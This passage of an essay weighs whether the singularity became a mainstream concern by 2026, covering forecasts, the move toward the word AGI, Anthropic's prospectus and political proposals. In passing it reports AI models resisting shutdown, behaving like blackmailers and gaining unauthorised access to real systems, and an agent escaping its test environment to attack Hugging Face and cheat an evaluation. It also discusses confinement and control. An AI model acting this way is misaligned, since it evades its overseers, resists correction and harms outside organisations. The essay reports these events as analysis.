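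Todd chose which forecasts to score, and a year and a half of unusually fast progress is a weak test. The failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected had all been too early. Events have also lagged slightly behind an even more aggressive forecast, *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which machines go from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the transition to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029, just inside Vinge's limit. They expect slower growth in computing and staff to delay it, not counting any help from AI itself.

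Vinge died in 2024, before anyone could tell whether the forecasts were right. Kurzweil's date of 2045 and Rattner's of 2050 are still about two decades away, and accurate forecasts a year or two ahead are weak evidence for either. Whether they prove right depends on whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement over that time and on how much of the remaining work has to wait for experiments.

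## Did the singularity become a mainstream subject?

By the end of 2026, investors were valuing companies that hoped to build superhuman machines at more than a trillion dollars, and a US senator was calling for a ban on such machines. Few of the people involved called this the singularity. Wood had predicted in 2008 that the "concept" would go mainstream, so the spread of the idea is a fairer test of his forecast than the use of the word.

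Wood made three claims, and any of them could come true without the others.

| Claim | What would count as success | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The idea will enter public discussion and stay there | General news coverage over many years that does not depend on one advocate, and few people still dismissing the idea as outlandish | A burst of articles about a book |
| Business plans will have to cover it | Ordinary companies plan for it, and investors mark down those that do not | Plans by companies that build AI, or plans to use AI as a tool |
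| Political agendas will have to cover it | Governments or legislators propose measures aimed at superhuman machines | Support for AI as an industry |

The last column is needed because almost everybody discusses AI now, and without it any mention of a chatbot would count in Wood's favour. He set a deadline only for business, "just a few years", which on a generous reading means about 2015.

### Why advocates dropped the word

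Academic philosophers had largely ignored the subject until Chalmers published his analysis in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. The journal later gave much of two issues to replies. About half of his paper was about uploading, but he also asked whether people could study a new AI safely by confining it to a simulated world. He concluded that no useful AI could be perfectly confined, because people would have to observe it to benefit from it, and it could influence them through what they observed.

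General readers still heard mostly about Kurzweil. In February 2011, Time put the singularity on its cover with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal".

The Singularity Institute held its last Summit in October 2012. It then sold the event and its name to Singularity University, the school Diamandis had announced in San Jose, which taught executives about fast-moving technology. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

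Bostrom explained in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, why he avoided the word "singularity". People used it in too many senses, he wrote, and it had picked up utopian associations that had nothing to do with his argument. He defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field of interest.

He argued that a very capable machine could be dangerous. A machine could have almost any goal, however intelligent it was, and most goals are easier to achieve if the machine stays switched on, acquires resources, and stops people from changing its goal. It could therefore come into conflict with people without being hostile to them, and by then it might be too capable to correct. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in 2014, and Sam Altman praised it on his blog early the next year. Both were among the founders of OpenAI in December 2015.

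OpenAI adopted a third term, artificial general intelligence or AGI, which Goertzel and others had used for years. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An employer could, at least in principle, check whether a system meets that definition. It is much harder to check whether the singularity has arrived under Kurzweil's definition, a period that irreversibly transforms human life.

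The new terms also let advocates make a weaker claim. AGI and superintelligence are kinds of machine, while the singularity is an event that such machines are supposed to cause. Someone can expect the machines and still agree with Kelly that not much will happen the morning after they arrive. Advocates who adopted the new terms no longer had to defend the singularity's date or suddenness, which critics had attacked most. Good's feedback loop remained in discussion as a separate idea, called recursive self-improvement.

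### What chatbots changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users within about two months. Most people had previously known the idea of a thinking machine from films or forecasts like Kurzweil's, but now they could try one and judge it for themselves.

The argument about superhuman machines reached the news soon afterwards. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 61 per cent of Americans said AI could threaten the future of humanity.

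Later surveys found Americans more uneasy than excited about AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. The same year, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. About 64 per cent said that nobody should build it until it is proved safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it, while 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute supports such restrictions, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. None of these polls measures how many people expect superhuman machines soon, because people can oppose something without believing it is coming.

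Altman (2025) revived the term in June 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity*, announcing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He added that so far it was much less weird than it should be. This fits the physics, since somebody who falls into a large black hole notices nothing special on crossing the horizon. But Vinge had used the horizon to mean that nobody can see what lies beyond it, while Altman went on to describe what he expected there. He thought new abilities would astonish people briefly and then become routine.

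At the San Jose Summit, Vinge had quoted a similar thought from the roboticist Hans Moravec: "It's not a singularity if you are riding the curve." If Moravec and Altman are right, no one will be able to name the day the singularity began, which makes it hard to refute the claim that it has already begun.

Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) puts the essay's readership at nearly 600,000, about 1,200 times the audience in San Jose, though opening a web page takes less commitment than buying a ticket. People hotly debated Altman's claim on social media, according to Kahn's *Past the event horizon?* (2025). In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but objected that "the default is for everything to be not fine".

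A year later Altman went further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Musk wrote much the same on X that week. An agent running on two OpenAI models had just broken out of its test environment, reached the internet, and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, so the confinement problem that worried Chalmers was now in the news.

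Wood was right that the idea would not go away. It has had steady attention since late 2022 at the latest, and that attention no longer depends on Kurzweil. Wood also thought people would stop dismissing it, but many still do. In April 2026 the Ars Technica writer compared Altman's forecasts to a teenager's first science-fiction novel and suspected that many were sales pitches. Quiroz-Gutierrez still had to explain the singularity to readers of a business magazine, and described it as a term "once associated mostly with science fiction".

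### Did business plans have to cover it?

One investor, Masayoshi Son, put the singularity at the centre of his plans, though two years after the generous deadline. Son, the head of the Japanese company SoftBank, told a conference in Barcelona in February 2017 that he was in a hurry to raise money because he expected superintelligence within thirty years. By May his Vision Fund had secured $93 billion. But Son was acting on his own belief, whereas Wood had imagined investors who would demand a section on the subject from everyone else.

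AI companies now routinely write such sections. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI is above all "a superintelligence research company". It also describes the loop he expects, in which AI improves research, the research produces better AI and robots, and the robots build the infrastructure for more powerful AI.

The document closest to the one Wood imagined is the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that more than 90 pages, about a third of the prospectus, cover risks. Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It discloses that models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down, and that four of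 its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. It also concedes that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

Anthropic's section on risk has 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. The length alone proves little, since the quantum computer maker Quantinuum used 50,400. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so lawyers have good reason to include everything. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, put extinction in the same headline as the Pentagon and the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive.

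Anthropic's business strategy is better evidence than the warnings. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get there. On that reading, Good's 1965 argument is now part of the case for investing in the company. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company, treating most problems with controlling its models as ordinary ones.

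The strategy is awkward for Anthropic, which had called for an industry-wide pause only months earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that in June, while preparing to go public, the company urged the pause and warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. That is consistent with wanting an industry-wide pause, because a company that stops while its competitors continue may fall behind. It also means that investors are funding a process that Anthropic wants everybody to be able to interrupt.

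Very few other businesses plan for anything like this. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in a filing of this kind. The prospectus would hardly have been news if companies had been covering the singularity routinely since 2015. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72 per cent of S&P 500 companies reported a material risk from AI in 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2023. But they worried most about their reputations and cybersecurity, which are risks from tools that already exist.

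So the business forecast did not come true by its deadline, and has since come true only for the AI industry and its investors. Some of those investors may not believe in superintelligence, since office software and programming assistants could earn large profits without it.

Ordinary companies may also have a good reason to leave the singularity out of their business plans. If Vinge was right that nobody can see past it, a shoe manufacturer can't usefully predict how it would affect sales. The company can plan for cheaper software, fewer clerks or new competitors because it can already observe those effects of AI.

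### Did political agendas have to cover it?

In a 2016 report on the future of AI, the Obama White House mentioned the possibility of an intelligence explosion but judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have "little impact on current policy". It expected general AI to be at least decades away.

Governments began to change their minds after ChatGPT. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence statement about extinction to the European Parliament. That November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India and Japan, agreed in a declaration at Bletchley Park that the most capable AI models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists models that copy themselves or train other models, a version of Good's loop, among the dangers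 that regulators should consider.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that exactly meets the standard in the table. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and prepare options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. In December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). These are only proposals, but the most successful of Wood's three claims was just that political agendas would have to cover the subject, and he set no date.

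The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is weaker evidence of mainstream interest in the singularity than its title suggests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to a single page calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", though in practice the companies police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Basu describes it as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures, so the companies were dealing with control problems they already had.

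On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella quotes the order's definition, which covers everything that American law already counts as AI, including any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people set, such as a program that recommends films. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay unchanged for now, and Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a new definition.

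The order gave official status to a term from the singularity debate, "Super Intelligence", but removed most of its meaning. On the White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, officials declare that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it. Good or Bostrom would have taken that as a plan to build a machine cleverer than any person, but the official definition is so broad that any country with a spam filter already has Super Intelligence.

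Other politicians noticed the difference. Governor Gavin Newsom told California agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Congressman Ted Lieu said that Congress would use the new term only for a large language model that was at or near superintelligence. Even the administration is inconsistent. Giella found that half of the twelve projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence still had "AI" in their names.

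Much of politics treats AI as an industry. Stanford University's AI Index counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, about nine times as many as in 2016, but the count includes every kind of AI. The meetings that began at Bletchley as the AI Safety Summit became the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in India. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the American delegation promoted exports and rejected global governance at the Indian meeting in February 2026. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), from a G20 meeting in North Carolina, opens with productivity, factory floors and small businesses. A politician can still have a respectable policy on AI without mentioning superhuman machines, an omission Wood thought would become a mark of incompetence.

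### From immortality to control

The people who made the singularity mainstream also changed its focus. Reporters wrote about Kurzweil's pills, robots in the bloodstream and immortality in 2008, but about blackmail, audits and machines that break out of tests in 2026.

Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed about the Hugging Face attack, denied that the singularity had arrived. He said it would involve people losing control of an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The OpenAI models had been pursuing a task people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The older definitions did not require loss of control. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion would include one that stayed under perfect human control, which Jackson would not count as the singularity.

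Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes to Kurzweil the idea of an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. That idea is much closer to Vinge's view than to Kurzweil's. The three schools of thought that Yudkowsky distinguished in 2007 were being conflated again.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, takes nearly the opposite view to Kurzweil, who hoped that people would merge with their machines. Giella quotes Wang urging leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI and saying he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of machines a thousand times more capable than themselves. Altman's 2025 essay still raises the possibility of merging, mentioning brain-computer interfaces and suggesting that some people will choose to "plug in", but only in a few lines. The essay is largely about cheap intelligence, robots and jobs.

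The way AI developed probably explains much of the change. Uploading is still out of reach, while language models soon raised practical questions about who would lose work and whether anyone could supervise the machines. Philosophers like Bostrom had prepared answers to the second question. Good and Vinge had raised these fears even earlier, but popular accounts in 2008 had mostly left them out.

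Wood's own interests moved in a similar direction. He filed his 2008 post under brain simulation, cryonics and Moore's Law, and in 2012 he was still writing about preserving brains with chemicals. In *The imminence of artificial consciousness*, Wood (2021) argued that AI can threaten people's jobs or lives without being conscious, just as a cruise missile is dangerous although it feels nothing. He had also come to think that conscious machines might arrive well before generally intelligent ones.

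Wood kept using the word, however. In *The Singularity Principles*, published in 2022 before OpenAI released ChatGPT that year, he complained of a "Singularity shadow", a set of bad habits among enthusiasts that put sensible people off the subject, such as naming exact dates, being complacent about the risks, and using one term for too many things. He had predicted in 2008 that nobody would be able to dismiss the singularity, and he was now trying to explain why so many people still did.
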